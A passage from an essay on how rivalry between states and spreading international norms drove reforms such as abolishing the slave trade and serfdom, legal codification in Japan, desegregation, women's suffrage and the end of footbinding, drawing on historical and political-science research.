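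Competition in the sugar trade, meanwhile, made the states that kept buying slaves richer at Britain's expense, although Kant had expected rivalry to favour liberty. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in rival slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell to 15 per cent by 1850.

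### How much did British force achieve?

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. *The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to measure what the naval patrols themselves achieved. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises its main findings. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, over 14 per cent of the British fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, though other estimates of the number freed are closer to 200,000. The higher figure is about 6 per cent of the roughly 3.2 million people whom slavers embarked during the campaign. The patrols may also have deterred some voyages, but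 Gwee and Tan found that the patrols' effect on the trade was modest at best. The large fall in the trade came with Brazil's law of 1850.

Both estimates could be right if Britain was responsible for the Brazilian law. Kaufmann and Pape treat the law as a result of British coercion, and the timing supports them, since it passed less than three months after the attacks on Brazilian harbours. Gwee and Tan also attribute it partly to the Aberdeen Act. But Brazilian ministers had their own reasons to act, because large imports of slaves in the late 1840s had left many planters well supplied and in debt to the traders, while officials feared revolts. If Brazil would soon have passed the law anyway, the figure of 80 per cent is much too high.

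British pressure worked in 1850 because it changed the policy of Brazil's government, which could police its own coast. The British navy had to find each slave ship at sea, whereas Brazilian officials could act against the people who landed and bought slaves. A powerful state may therefore achieve more by getting another government to enforce a ban than by trying to enforce it from outside.

Gwee and Tan also studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols. Members' ideology explained their support better than anything else, which counts against the view that they kept the patrols for profit. It is less clear whether they voted from their own convictions or to satisfy their voters'. Kaufmann and Pape emphasise the voters. In elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the main parties was between 4 and 16 per cent of the national vote. This was smaller than the Dissenters' share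 of the electorate, so neither party could safely offend them.

### Did anti-slavery serve British power?

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery when the sugar colonies were already in decline and British capitalism no longer needed them. Kaufmann and Pape call this thesis discredited, because the slave trade and sugar production were both booming before 1807. Leon Ablan (2024) still describes two camps of historians, one following Williams and the other following Seymour Drescher, who named his 1977 book *Econocide* after the damage that abolition did to the British economy.

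A related objection is that the campaign gave Britain control of the sea and a foothold in Africa. Kaufmann and Pape reply that the West African naval bases were thousands of miles from the main trade routes and had almost no other use until the European conquest of Africa in the 1880s, which nobody could have foreseen in 1807. They concede that Lagos, which Britain attacked in 1851 and annexed ten years later, had commercial promise. The campaign also improved Britain's reputation. Wills (2012), in *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, considers the West African patrols instrumental in changing the country's image from prolific slave trader to principal emancipator of enslaved Africans. By 1850 some politicians opposed withdrawing the patrols because it would damage national prestige.

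The objection is much stronger for the later nineteenth century. At a conference in Brussels in 1889–90, European governments agreed that colonial administration and armed stations in the interior were among the best means of ending the African slave trade, which made conquest look like a duty. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his Congo state as an anti-slavery venture but ran it with forced labour. In Northern Nigeria, where British officials had cited slave-raiding as a reason for conquest, the colonial government left many slaves with their owners and did not fully outlaw slavery until 1936. These cases show that once a reform became a mark of civilisation, a strong state could use a weaker state's failure to adopt it as grounds for taking over, though they do not show that the campaigners of 1807 wanted an empire.

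British conduct was also inconsistent while the campaign was under way. *After 1833*, Mulhern's thesis on Britain's ties to Brazilian slavery, documents Britons and British companies that went on owning and investing in slaves there long after emancipation in the empire. Many of the people the navy rescued did not become free in any ordinary sense. In the Indian Ocean, according to Portail Esclavage Réunion's *The slave trade*, virtually all of them became indentured labourers for the army, missions, plantations or households. The navy rescued about 22,000 people in that ocean between 1807 and 1888, while traders there enslaved between 800,000 and more than 2 million from 1860 to 1890 alone.

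### Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia

By the twentieth century, slavery could endanger a state's standing. Ethiopia gained a seat in the League of Nations in 1923 by promising to act against slavery, and Ras Tafari, its regent, hoped that membership would protect the country. Decrees in 1924 and 1931 provided for slaves to be freed in stages. But Ethiopia's enemies could now condemn it for falling short of its promise. In September 1935 the Italian government told the League that Ethiopia had broken its commitments on slavery and did not deserve membership. Italy invaded the next month, and its commanders proclaimed the slaves free as they advanced.

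Ras Tafari, by then the emperor Haile Selassie, returned to power in 1941 after British and Ethiopian forces defeated the Italians. In 1942 he abolished the legal status of slavery altogether. Several influences contributed to this. Ethiopia's unkept promise to the League was still held against it, Italian rule had disrupted relations between owners and slaves, and the emperor needed British support while he re-established an independent government. The League's condition probably hastened abolition, but Ethiopia took nineteen years to fulfil its promise, which suggests that the condition was not enough by itself.

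Saudi Arabia resisted longer. In a 1927 treaty its founder, Ibn Saud, promised to help Britain suppress the slave trade, and in 1936 he banned the import of slaves by sea, but owning slaves remained legal. The monarchy became less secure in September 1962, when army officers overthrew the ruler of neighbouring Yemen. Egypt sent troops to support the officers, and its broadcasts attacked the Saudi royal family as backward and corrupt. The Saudi government needed American protection, and the Kennedy administration wanted reforms. In November Crown Prince Faisal announced a ten-point programme that included abolishing slavery and compensating owners.

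Faisal presented abolition as a fulfilment of Islamic law, which encourages owners to free their slaves, so that he didn't appear to be giving in to foreigners. But the timing suggests that rivalry also mattered. Slavery had become a weakness in the contest with Egypt for the loyalty of Arabs, including Saudi subjects, and it embarrassed the ally on whom the monarchy depended. Oil revenue also made it easier to compensate the owners. The Egyptian threat resembles the fear and shame Gibbon described more than competition for trade, because it endangered Saudi Arabia's legitimacy rather than its exports.

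### A domestic reform with a navy behind it

Britain's power determined how far abolition spread but had little to do with why Britain adopted it. Religious fear, a close party contest and the needs of a wartime government produced the ban of 1807. Another powerful state with different religious movements might have spent as much effort on another cause. Kaufmann and Pape likewise warn that costly moral campaigns may come from a single state in the middle of domestic upheaval, and that other societies may not welcome what it tries to impose.

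The campaign's domestic origins also helped it last. British politicians had to satisfy voters who thought their own nation's soul was at risk, whether or not other countries cooperated. A government concerned mainly with sharing the burden would have had reason to stop when others refused to contribute. Foreign resistance could even strengthen support, because it allowed abolitionists to argue that Britain had to set an example for the world.

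Even so, Britain could coerce only weaker states. Portugal and Brazil gave way to force, while France and the United States stopped importing slaves on their own and obstructed British searches for decades. No other state could have coerced Britain. If the coalition of 1806–07 had failed, the British navy would have kept protecting the largest slave-trading fleet in the world, and reform would have had to wait for another change in British politics.

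## When does rivalry push a state to reform?

Britain used its navy to make weaker states give up the slave trade. Governments have also ended old practices without being ordered to, because they had lost a war, wanted equal treatment from stronger states, or feared losing allies. Kant expected that rulers who wanted power would reform for such reasons. Rivalry pushes a state to reform only if the reform would make the state stronger or better regarded, and its leaders believe that it would. If the leaders want a better reputation, foreigners must also be able to see the change.

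### Prussia after Jena

Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. King Frederick William III lost half his territory, and French troops occupied the rest. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Reform, Prussian-style*, he agreed to reforms because he was desperate to survive. The October Edict of 1807 abolished serfdom, under which peasants owed their lord labour and could not leave his estate without permission. Peasants with secure rights to their farms became free at once, and the rest were to become free in November 1810.

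A month before the edict, the former minister Karl August von Hardenberg told the king in *On the Reorganization of the Prussian State* that the principles of the French Revolution had become too strong to resist. A state that rejected them "must either look to its downfall or to their forced adoption". He wanted the government to carry out its own peaceful revolution by ending hereditary bondage immediately, opening every office to people of merit, making all men liable for military service and no longer caning soldiers. He expected that removing legal differences between nobles, townspeople and peasants would also improve the army. But he thought the labour that peasants owed for their land was often no burden, and he saw no need to abolish it.

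The king gave different reasons in public. In *The Prussian “October Edict” of 1807*, published by German History in Documents and Images, he appealed to justice and to the need to revive farming after the war, since serfdom reduced the value of labour. His preamble did not mention the army or France, but he had good reason not to discuss rearmament in a public edict while French troops were still in the country.

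Historians disagree about how much the defeat at Jena achieved. *Battle of Jena* (Soefje 2025) found that Prussian officers had discussed or suggested all the army reforms of 1807–13 before the war, and that the king had approved a modern general staff in 1803. But Prussia had beaten the French in almost every major engagement of their previous war, in the 1790s, so for a decade many officers reasonably but wrongly doubted that they had much to learn. Jena convinced the king that reform was needed and removed many of its opponents. Even then, the king and the nobility resisted a citizen army, which might have strengthened the state, because commoners who fought for their country might claim the same rights as nobles.

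It is also unclear how much serfdom remained in 1807. Peasants on the royal domains were already free, as the king acknowledged in the edict. Kopsidis and Bromley (2021), in *Explaining German Economic Modernization*, describe the reforms as part of a gradual change and cite research indicating that serfdom had mostly vanished from Prussia during the eighteenth century. They also note that Prussia's rulers debated internal reform throughout that century because they wanted Prussia to become and remain a great power. If they are right, Jena mattered less than the traditional account suggests, but rivalry may have mattered more, because it put steady pressure on Prussia over several generations.

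In 2011 the economist Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors argued that France imposed reforms on the German territories it controlled, and that other German states followed late and reluctantly to defend themselves. *The French revolution and German industrialization* (Kopsidis and Bromley, 2015) corrected the dates of three reforms: a civil code, changes to landholding and the abolition of guilds. By 1850 these had been in force for an average of 32.8 years in the territories that France had controlled, compared with 28.5 years in other territories west of the river Elbe and 32.0 years in those east of it. These figures count against the claim that unoccupied states lagged far behind. They do not rule out fear of France as a motive, since a frightened government might reform quickly.

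Prussian peasants waited much longer for freedom in practice. They had to negotiate with their lords to buy out the services they still owed, which took until well into the second half of the century. In *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024) accept that Prussia reformed partly because of the threat from Napoleon, but they studied why some counties freed their serfs faster than others. In counties with more water mills per head in 1819, which the landed elite owned, lords tended to free a larger share of their serfs between 1821 and 1848 and to accept lower payments. The paper argues that industrial work requires care, which owners cannot easily get by punishing people, so lords with more industrial property gained more from free workers and had more reason to free their serfs early.

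### Russia after the Crimean War

Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–56 to Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs. According to *Reform in the Russian Army, 1856–1861* (2017), historians have agreed unanimously that the humiliation in Crimea led directly to emancipation.

Dmitry Miliutin, a general who became war minister in 1861, made the most specific official argument linking military rivalry to the end of serfdom. Harihareswara (2001) summarises it in notes on a university lecture course. Russia's army was too large to afford in peacetime but too small to defend the country in a major war. A small standing army with a large reserve would solve both problems, but the government would have to train serfs as soldiers and then send them back to their villages, where they might join or lead revolts. Miliutin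 concluded that Russia had to end serfdom before it could have a modern reserve. The government introduced general conscription with a reserve in 1874, which suggests he meant the argument seriously.

Harihareswara's lecturer warned the class not to treat this as the whole explanation. Alexander II gave another reason in 1856, when he told the Moscow nobility that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. History Today's *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861* describes the military arguments as an addition to older social and economic ones. Historians also point to the growing influence of educated Russians who wanted reform. The historian Mikhail Dolbilov, citing Daniel Field, emphasises that the lawmakers' own thinking was contradictory and ambiguous, which makes it harder to attribute the law to a single calculation about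 the army.

Defeat in the Crimean War is still the best explanation of why Russia abolished serfdom when it did. Alexander II's father, Nicholas I, had called serfdom an evil in 1842 but thought that interfering with it would be more dangerous than leaving it alone. He had appointed several secret committees on the subject, with little result. After the war, keeping serfdom looked dangerous too. When the government freed the serfs, it protected the landowners' finances by compensating them for the land that peasants received, and it required the peasants to repay the government over 49 years.

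### Japan and the unequal treaties

In 1858 Japan signed treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands under the threat of naval force. The treaties limited Japan's control of its tariffs and let foreigners in Japan answer to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. Western governments defended the consular courts partly by arguing that Japanese law was cruel. The government that took power in 1868 wanted equal treaties, so it needed laws that Western governments would accept. This resembled conditionality, but Japanese leaders chose the goal themselves and wrote most of the details.

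Foreign scrutiny began to affect Japanese law before the government had written any codes. In 1872 a court in Yokohama freed more than 200 Chinese labourers from a Peruvian ship, the *María Luz*. The captain's lawyer objected that Japan itself allowed families to sell their daughters into brothels. That October the government banned the sale of people and released prostitutes from their contracts. Brothels soon reopened, officially as houses renting rooms to women who worked there by choice, but many of the women were still bound by debt. In 1873 the government took down the public notices banning Christianity, after Western officials had complained about the ban to a Japanese mission touring their countries.

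The government also hired a French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, to draft new codes. He protested in 1875 when he found officials torturing a suspect. In 1876 Japan dropped the rule that a conviction required a confession, and in 1879 it abolished judicial torture. In 1880 it issued a penal code based on French law. The code applied the same punishments to former samurai and commoners, barred courts from punishing acts that no law had forbidden, and made hanging the only method of execution.

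Civil law was harder to change because it affected the family. Japan's parliament postponed Boissonade's civil code in 1892 after critics warned that it would destroy loyalty and filial piety. The code that replaced it in 1898 gave the head of a household power over his relatives' marriages and place of residence, and required a wife to get her husband's consent for important transactions. Western governments did not object, since French law also subordinated wives to their husbands. Japan could win equal standing by meeting the standards of the states that judged it, so the treaties gave it no reason to exceed those standards.

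In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan, and Japan promised that the new codes would be in force first. The courts closed in 1899. Law reform was probably necessary to end them but may not have been sufficient, because Japan was also becoming a military power and Britain wanted a counterweight to Russia in Asia. The Japanese government also had domestic reasons for the codes, since it was replacing the separate laws of more than 250 feudal domains. By 1894 Japan had imposed an unequal treaty on Korea, so wanting equal treatment had not led it to oppose such treaties in general.

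### Civil rights in the Cold War

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union competed for support in Asia, Africa and Latin America, while many American states still required black and white children to attend separate schools. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) used State Department records to show how closely American diplomats followed foreign reactions to racism in the United States. In December 1946 the American consulate in Fiji told Washington about a local newspaper article on racial persecution, including the lynching of four black people in Georgia. A columnist in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, called segregation in Washington "the greatest propaganda gift any country could give the Kremlin".

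Some diplomats responded by trying to improve the coverage. The consul in Fiji planned to raise the article with the editor, and embassy officials in Ceylon planned to write a description of the island's own caste system. A government competing for opinion abroad can argue with its critics or change the subject, which is easier than reforming. The Truman administration, though, came to treat civil rights as part of its foreign policy.

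In December 1952 the Justice Department submitted a brief to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, a group of school segregation cases. The department argued that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. It quoted a letter from the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown over the previous six years and that foreign critics had singled out school segregation. Restaurants and hotels in Washington turned away dark-skinned foreign officials until they established that they were not Americans. The department said the Court could decide the cases on narrower grounds, but asked it to reject "separate but equal" schooling if it reached that question. In 1954 the Court unanimously ruled against segregated public schools.

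The diplomatic records are better evidence of the government's motives than the brief, because officials wrote them for colleagues rather than to win a case. Neither source shows what persuaded the judges, and the Court's opinion in *Brown* did not mention foreign relations. Dudziak calls the Cold War one critical factor among others, including moral conviction and pressure from black Americans. President Truman also wanted black votes in the 1948 election.

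Critics of the Cold War explanation credit the domestic civil rights movement instead. Lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had been challenging segregated education since the 1930s. In 1938, before the Cold War, they persuaded the Supreme Court that Missouri could not deny a black applicant the legal education it offered white students within the state. Activists also drew attention to violence that foreign newspapers then reported. Without the movement, the Court would have had no school cases to decide, even though Soviet broadcasters could still have reported lynchings. Foreign rivalry more plausibly explains why the federal government took the plaintiffs' side.

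The same rivalry gave the government a reason to silence activists. In 1950 the State Department cancelled the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism abroad. In 1951 federal prosecutors charged W. E. B. Du Bois, a founder of the NAACP, with failing to register as a foreign agent, though a judge acquitted him. Segregationists meanwhile accused the civil rights movement of serving communism. Competition for foreign opinion can encourage a government to end a wrong or punish the people who publicise it.

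Rivalry can also reward reforms that exist mainly on paper. In later work, Dudziak observed that the *Brown* ruling's formal legal change helped the United States' image whether or not schools desegregated. Ten years after the ruling, only about 1 per cent of black pupils in the former Confederate states attended school with white pupils. The federal government reacted more strongly when the world could see resistance to desegregation. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to protect nine black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, and told television viewers that America's enemies were gloating over the incident.

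### Did the Cold War expand the welfare state?

The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1990 that fear of communism had produced full employment and social security in Western Europe. Stalin, he wrote, was "good for the common people in the West", whatever he did to the Russians. Obinger and Schmitt first tested this idea statistically in *Guns and Butter* (2011), using data from 1961 to 1989 on 16 Western European countries and five members of the Soviet-led economic bloc (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union). They examined whether yearly changes in each country's social spending, as a share of its economy, followed changes in the rival bloc, after allowing for income, growth, employment, the number of older people and lasting differences between countries.

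When average spending in the rival bloc rose by one percentage point, a country's own spending rose by an estimated 0.28 points the following year. In 18 rich democracies, social spending rose from 10.6 to 21.5 per cent of GDP between 1960 and 1990, or about 0.36 points a year. If spending in the rival bloc rose at that rate, the estimate implies that each country on the other side would spend about 0.1 points more the following year, a modest effect that could add up over decades.

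The estimate remained significant when Obinger and Schmitt allowed for influence within each bloc, but the evidence is weaker for the West, which was Hobsbawm's subject. When they tested the 16 Western countries alone, the estimate for the whole period was 0.06 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they found a clear effect only in the 1970s. Countries close to the rival bloc did not respond more strongly, although their citizens could learn more about life on the other side, and Western countries with strong communist parties did not either.

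An event that raised spending in both blocs at nearly the same time could also explain some of the result. The main version of the test gives every Western country the same measure of Eastern spending in a given year, and every Eastern country the same measure of Western spending. The researchers therefore cannot compare Western countries that faced more competition with others that faced less in the same year. Their finding held when they checked for a general trend and for the oil crises of the 1970s, but other events that affected both blocs could still be mistaken for rivalry.

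Historical evidence from the East makes the mechanism more credible. People there compared their lives with Western prosperity, and communist governments that could not win free elections needed another way to secure loyalty. After unrest in Poland, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev urged the Polish government to modernise its social policy. In East Germany, which the statistical test left out for lack of data, Erich Honecker's government expanded social benefits in the 1970s. East Germany had already responded to Western competition more harshly by building the Berlin Wall in 1961, after about 3.6 million people had left for West Germany. The wall made it much harder to leave, though many people could still compare their lives with those they saw on Western television.

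### Defeat without reform

Prussia, Russia and Japan are well-known examples because they reformed, so they can make foreign pressure look more effective than it usually is. A government that loses a war learns that it is weaker than its rival, but not which of the rival's institutions made the difference. After Britain defeated China in 1842 and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, many Chinese officials concluded that the foreigners' main advantage was their weapons. They built arsenals and bought warships but left most of the legal system alone, including judicial torture and execution by slicing.

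China changed its criminal law only after it had lost another war, to Japan in 1895, and foreign armies had occupied Beijing again in 1900. In 1902 Britain promised to give up its consular courts in China once it was satisfied with Chinese law and the way it was administered. China abolished execution by slicing in 1905 and began to write new codes, partly on the Japanese model. But the imperial government fell in 1912, and decades of civil conflict followed. Britain kept its courts until 1943, when it needed China as an ally against Japan.

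## How does a reform become an international norm?

Prussia, Russia and Japan each reformed in response to a particular war or treaty. A government may also reform because most other states have come to consider an old practice unacceptable. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for states or people. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argued that international norms pass through three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Scholars still treat this "life cycle" as the standard account.

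### The life cycle of a norm

A norm emerges when campaigners persuade some governments that a familiar practice is wrong. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant pressed governments to treat army medics and the wounded as neutrals, and helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Campaigners at this stage challenge existing ideas of proper conduct, so they sometimes behave improperly on purpose, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and broke windows.

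A norm cascade begins once enough states have adopted the norm to put pressure on the rest. Adoption then speeds up, even in countries where few citizens demand the change. Governments, campaigners and international organisations praise states that comply, and criticise or penalise those that do not. Leaders may comply because they want to belong to a respected group or to think well of themselves. They may also worry about their citizens, who judge a government partly by what foreigners say about it. This process is mostly emulation, with some coercion.

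In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Law schools, military academies and other professional schools teach it as routine. For example, few people now argue about whether women should vote. In 2020, the Pew Research Center found that none of 198 countries and territories barred women from voting because of their sex, though some hold no national elections.

Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify their conduct, and treat the conduct itself as a separate question. The United States, for example, kept land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which suggests that it recognised a norm against them.

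In "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely begins to spread rapidly among states before about a third of them have adopted it. They call this a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody had explained why such tipping points occur or how to predict them. Some states also matter more than others, either because the reform cannot work without them or because other governments respect their judgement.

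### The land-mine treaty of 1997

Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point for the ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, when about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported it. In mid-1997 Britain and France, which both produced mines, agreed to support the treaty. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela also influenced other governments, especially in Africa. In December, 122 states signed the treaty at a conference in Ottawa, according to the Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. They went ahead even though the United States refused to join.

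The treaty's official history, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, makes the date of the tipping point less certain. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to pursue a binding ban. If those votes count as support, the campaign had won over more than a third of all states five months before May 1997. Canada had already asked governments, in October 1996, to agree on a treaty within a year. In June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a ban, and negotiators adopted the text in September. Much of the jump between May and December may therefore reflect the diplomatic timetable. Governments that had decided at different times all signed in the same week because the treaty was not open for signature until then.

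### Thresholds and luck

Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that a small difference between two groups can decide whether a change spreads. Each member of a group has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that member will.

Suppose the first of ten states will adopt a reform even if no other state has, the second will adopt it once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. The first state adopts the reform, then the second, then the third, and eventually all ten do. If the second state instead waits for two others, the first still adopts the reform, but no other state follows because they are all waiting for at least two adopters.

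The two groups have almost the same average threshold, 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second. Yet a historian might see a triumph of conscience in the first group and one eccentric state in the second. Granovetter, who used the example of a crowd of 100 potential rioters, warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Universal adoption does not prove that a reform is right, or even that most governments were keen on it, since the tenth state acted only because nine others had. A reform that fails to spread may be just as good as one that succeeds. In the second group, where the reform stalled, a campaign that won over any one of the nine remaining governments would bring in all the others.

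An accident of domestic politics can lead a state to adopt a reform early, and that extra adopter can keep the reform spreading. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members each had a threshold, the number of others who had to act before they would, and a small chance of acting against it. In groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone when members followed their thresholds exactly. With a little randomness, the cascades reached everyone. Outcomes in groups of ten remained unpredictable. If states behave similarly, one government's hesitation is less likely to stop a reform when there are many states. This supports the claim that variety helps to correct errors. But randomness also started cascades in groups whose members had little interest in the outcome, so a large number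 of states could also help a bad practice spread.

### Votes for women

The best statistical evidence for the life cycle comes from women's suffrage. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied when women gained the vote in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. Over the century, international links increasingly influenced the timing, while national politics and organisations mattered less and less.

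Finnemore and Sikkink put the threshold for women's suffrage at 1930. According to their summary of the research, no country before then gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. By 1930, 82 years after the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, twenty states had adopted the reform. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to adopt it, ten to twenty years before stronger states such as Britain and the United States.

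In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) gives more weight to force and party politics. She divides countries by how women gained the vote.

| Route to women's suffrage | Share of countries (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Gradual: some men could vote first | 44 |
| Imposed by a conqueror or colonial power | 28 |
| Universal: men and women gained the vote together | 15 |
| Hybrid: often a new constitution after a dictatorship | 14 |

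In more than a quarter of countries, a stronger state decided whether women could vote. Teele argues that in the gradual cases, politicians gave women the vote when they faced close elections and expected women to support their party. Suffrage movements helped persuade them by showing how many women they could mobilise. In Quebec in 1939, the Liberals hoped that women's votes would help them win a future election. Conservatives in Chile expected Catholic women to vote for them. In 32 countries that Teele examined, the heads of state who presided over the reform were almost evenly divided between left, centre and right.

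The two accounts are compatible, since international campaigns may have put suffrage on the agenda while party competition determined when it passed. Teele accepts that a few countries, such as Turkey, enfranchised women without a large local movement. But early reform was also partly international. The historian Marino (2020), in *The International History of the U.S. Suffrage Movement*, argues that even the American campaign was profoundly international.

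The tipping point depends on which countries one counts. Teele finds that more than thirty had given women equal voting rights by 1930, partly because she includes countries that the Soviet Union absorbed. The later surge also includes many new states. Since 1950, every new constitution that let men vote has let women vote on the same terms. A government writing its first constitution had no established male electorate to persuade, so it could easily copy the prevailing model.

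### How activists use foreign pressure

Activists whose government ignores them can look for allies abroad. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. Local groups send evidence to foreign campaigners, who persuade their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the government that refused to listen.

After the Argentine military seized power in 1976, it abducted and secretly killed thousands of people. Relatives and local human rights groups gave evidence to Amnesty International and other foreign organisations, and the United States cut military aid. In 1978 Argentina agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in return for American export credit. Disappearances fell sharply around this time. Keck and Sikkink attribute part of the decline to foreign pressure, though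 the military had by then killed or driven out most of its armed opponents and may have had less reason to continue.

OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a broader test by Amanda Murdie and David Davis, which covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004. As the boomerang pattern predicts, they found that criticism from human rights organisations improved a government's conduct if such organisations were also active inside the country, or if other governments and international bodies joined in.

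The pattern requires a foreign government that is independent of the accused state and willing to act, so it is a modern form of the outside restraint that Gibbon described. It also lets foreign campaigners influence which wrongs receive attention. For example, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2007 that the main child-protection organisations had largely ignored children born of wartime rape.

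### Footbinding and national honour

Foreign opinion can help reformers even when no foreign government makes a demand. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, bending the toes under and tightening the bandages until the foot was permanently deformed. The Manchu rulers of the Qing dynasty, whose own people did not follow the custom, banned it several times in the seventeenth century. Families ignored the bans, partly because a girl with unbound feet was hard to marry off, and the government gave up in 1668.

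The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that educated Chinese had long known the moral arguments against footbinding. In the late nineteenth century, many of them also began to see it as a national disgrace. Christian missionaries had founded a society against footbinding in Xiamen in the 1870s, and Chinese reformers took up the cause in large numbers after Japan defeated China in 1895. In 1898 the scholar Kang Youwei told the emperor that foreigners ridiculed China for the custom. The court issued an edict against it in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912.

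Shame gave the elite a reason to oppose footbinding, but parents still had to find husbands for their daughters. Reform societies therefore asked members to pledge that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, argued in 1996 that these pledges worked because each family could stop once enough others had. He cites figures from Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

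After studying more than 1,800 elderly rural women, the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates concluded in 2017 that mothers had bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at handwork such as spinning, and stopped when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work. This economic account may explain the decline of footbinding in villages that campaigners seldom reached, but it does not explain why scholars who had tolerated the custom began to campaign against it in the 1890s.

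Foreign criticism can also make people more attached to a practice. In Kenya in 1929, Scottish missionaries required Kikuyu Christians to renounce the genital cutting of girls. Many left the mission churches and set up their own schools, and the practice became a symbol of resistance to British rule. The missionaries worked under a colonial government that had taken Kikuyu land, so it was easy to present their demand as another attack on the Kikuyu. In China, by contrast, respected local scholars had argued against footbinding in the name of their own nation.

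### Do human rights treaties change conduct?

Governments can also accept a norm on paper and ignore it in practice. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) examined whether governments' conduct improved with the number of major UN human rights treaties, from none to six, that their states had ratified. The study covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and scored each government from 1 to 5 on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, with higher scores for less repression. Its model controlled for earlier conduct, income, population, trade and level of democracy.

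States that had ratified more treaties treated their people worse. In the model, ratifying all six treaties was associated with about as much extra repression as a 17-point fall on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) treated their people better, but offsetting the difference associated with six treaties would take about 1,400 additional organisations, and the average was 495. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995.

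Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Governments ratify the treaties because nobody can enforce them, and some then use ratification to deflect criticism. But campaigners can hold a government to its promise, so even an insincere commitment may eventually help.

The negative result may come partly from the data. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, has argued that the human rights reports behind such scores became stricter over time. If so, the same conduct would earn a lower score in 1999 than in 1976. Because states had also ratified more treaties by 1999, ratification would appear to make conduct worse. When Fariss corrected for the stricter standards, he found that states with more ratifications generally treated people better. This makes it doubtful that the treaties increased repression, though it does not show that they caused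 the better treatment.

Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties help mainly in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. A treaty can put a reform on the government's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and encourage people to organise. It adds little in an established democracy that already protects the right, and people in a secure dictatorship cannot safely use it. Simmons studied treaties separately and tried to distinguish the effect of ratifying from a government's reasons for ratifying, using factors such as its legal tradition and whether its neighbours had ratified. Ratifying the convention against torture was associated with less torture in transitional countries but not in stable dictatorships. Her findings suggest that a treaty cannot replace independent courts and freedom to organise at home.

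### When shaming fails

In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) tested whether publicity improves governments' conduct. She followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and recorded whether each had been criticized by Amnesty International, by *Newsweek* or *The Economist*, or by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared governments' conduct the following year, allowing for their earlier records, wars, income and other differences.

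Political rights, such as fair elections, often improved slightly after criticism, while killing and torture usually continued or increased. A government criticised by all three sources scored about 0.14 points worse on a torture scale from 0 to 2 the next year than an otherwise similar government criticised by none. The improvement in political rights was not statistically significant in the main test. A version of the test that tried to account for why some countries attract more criticism gave a larger estimate, which was borderline significant.

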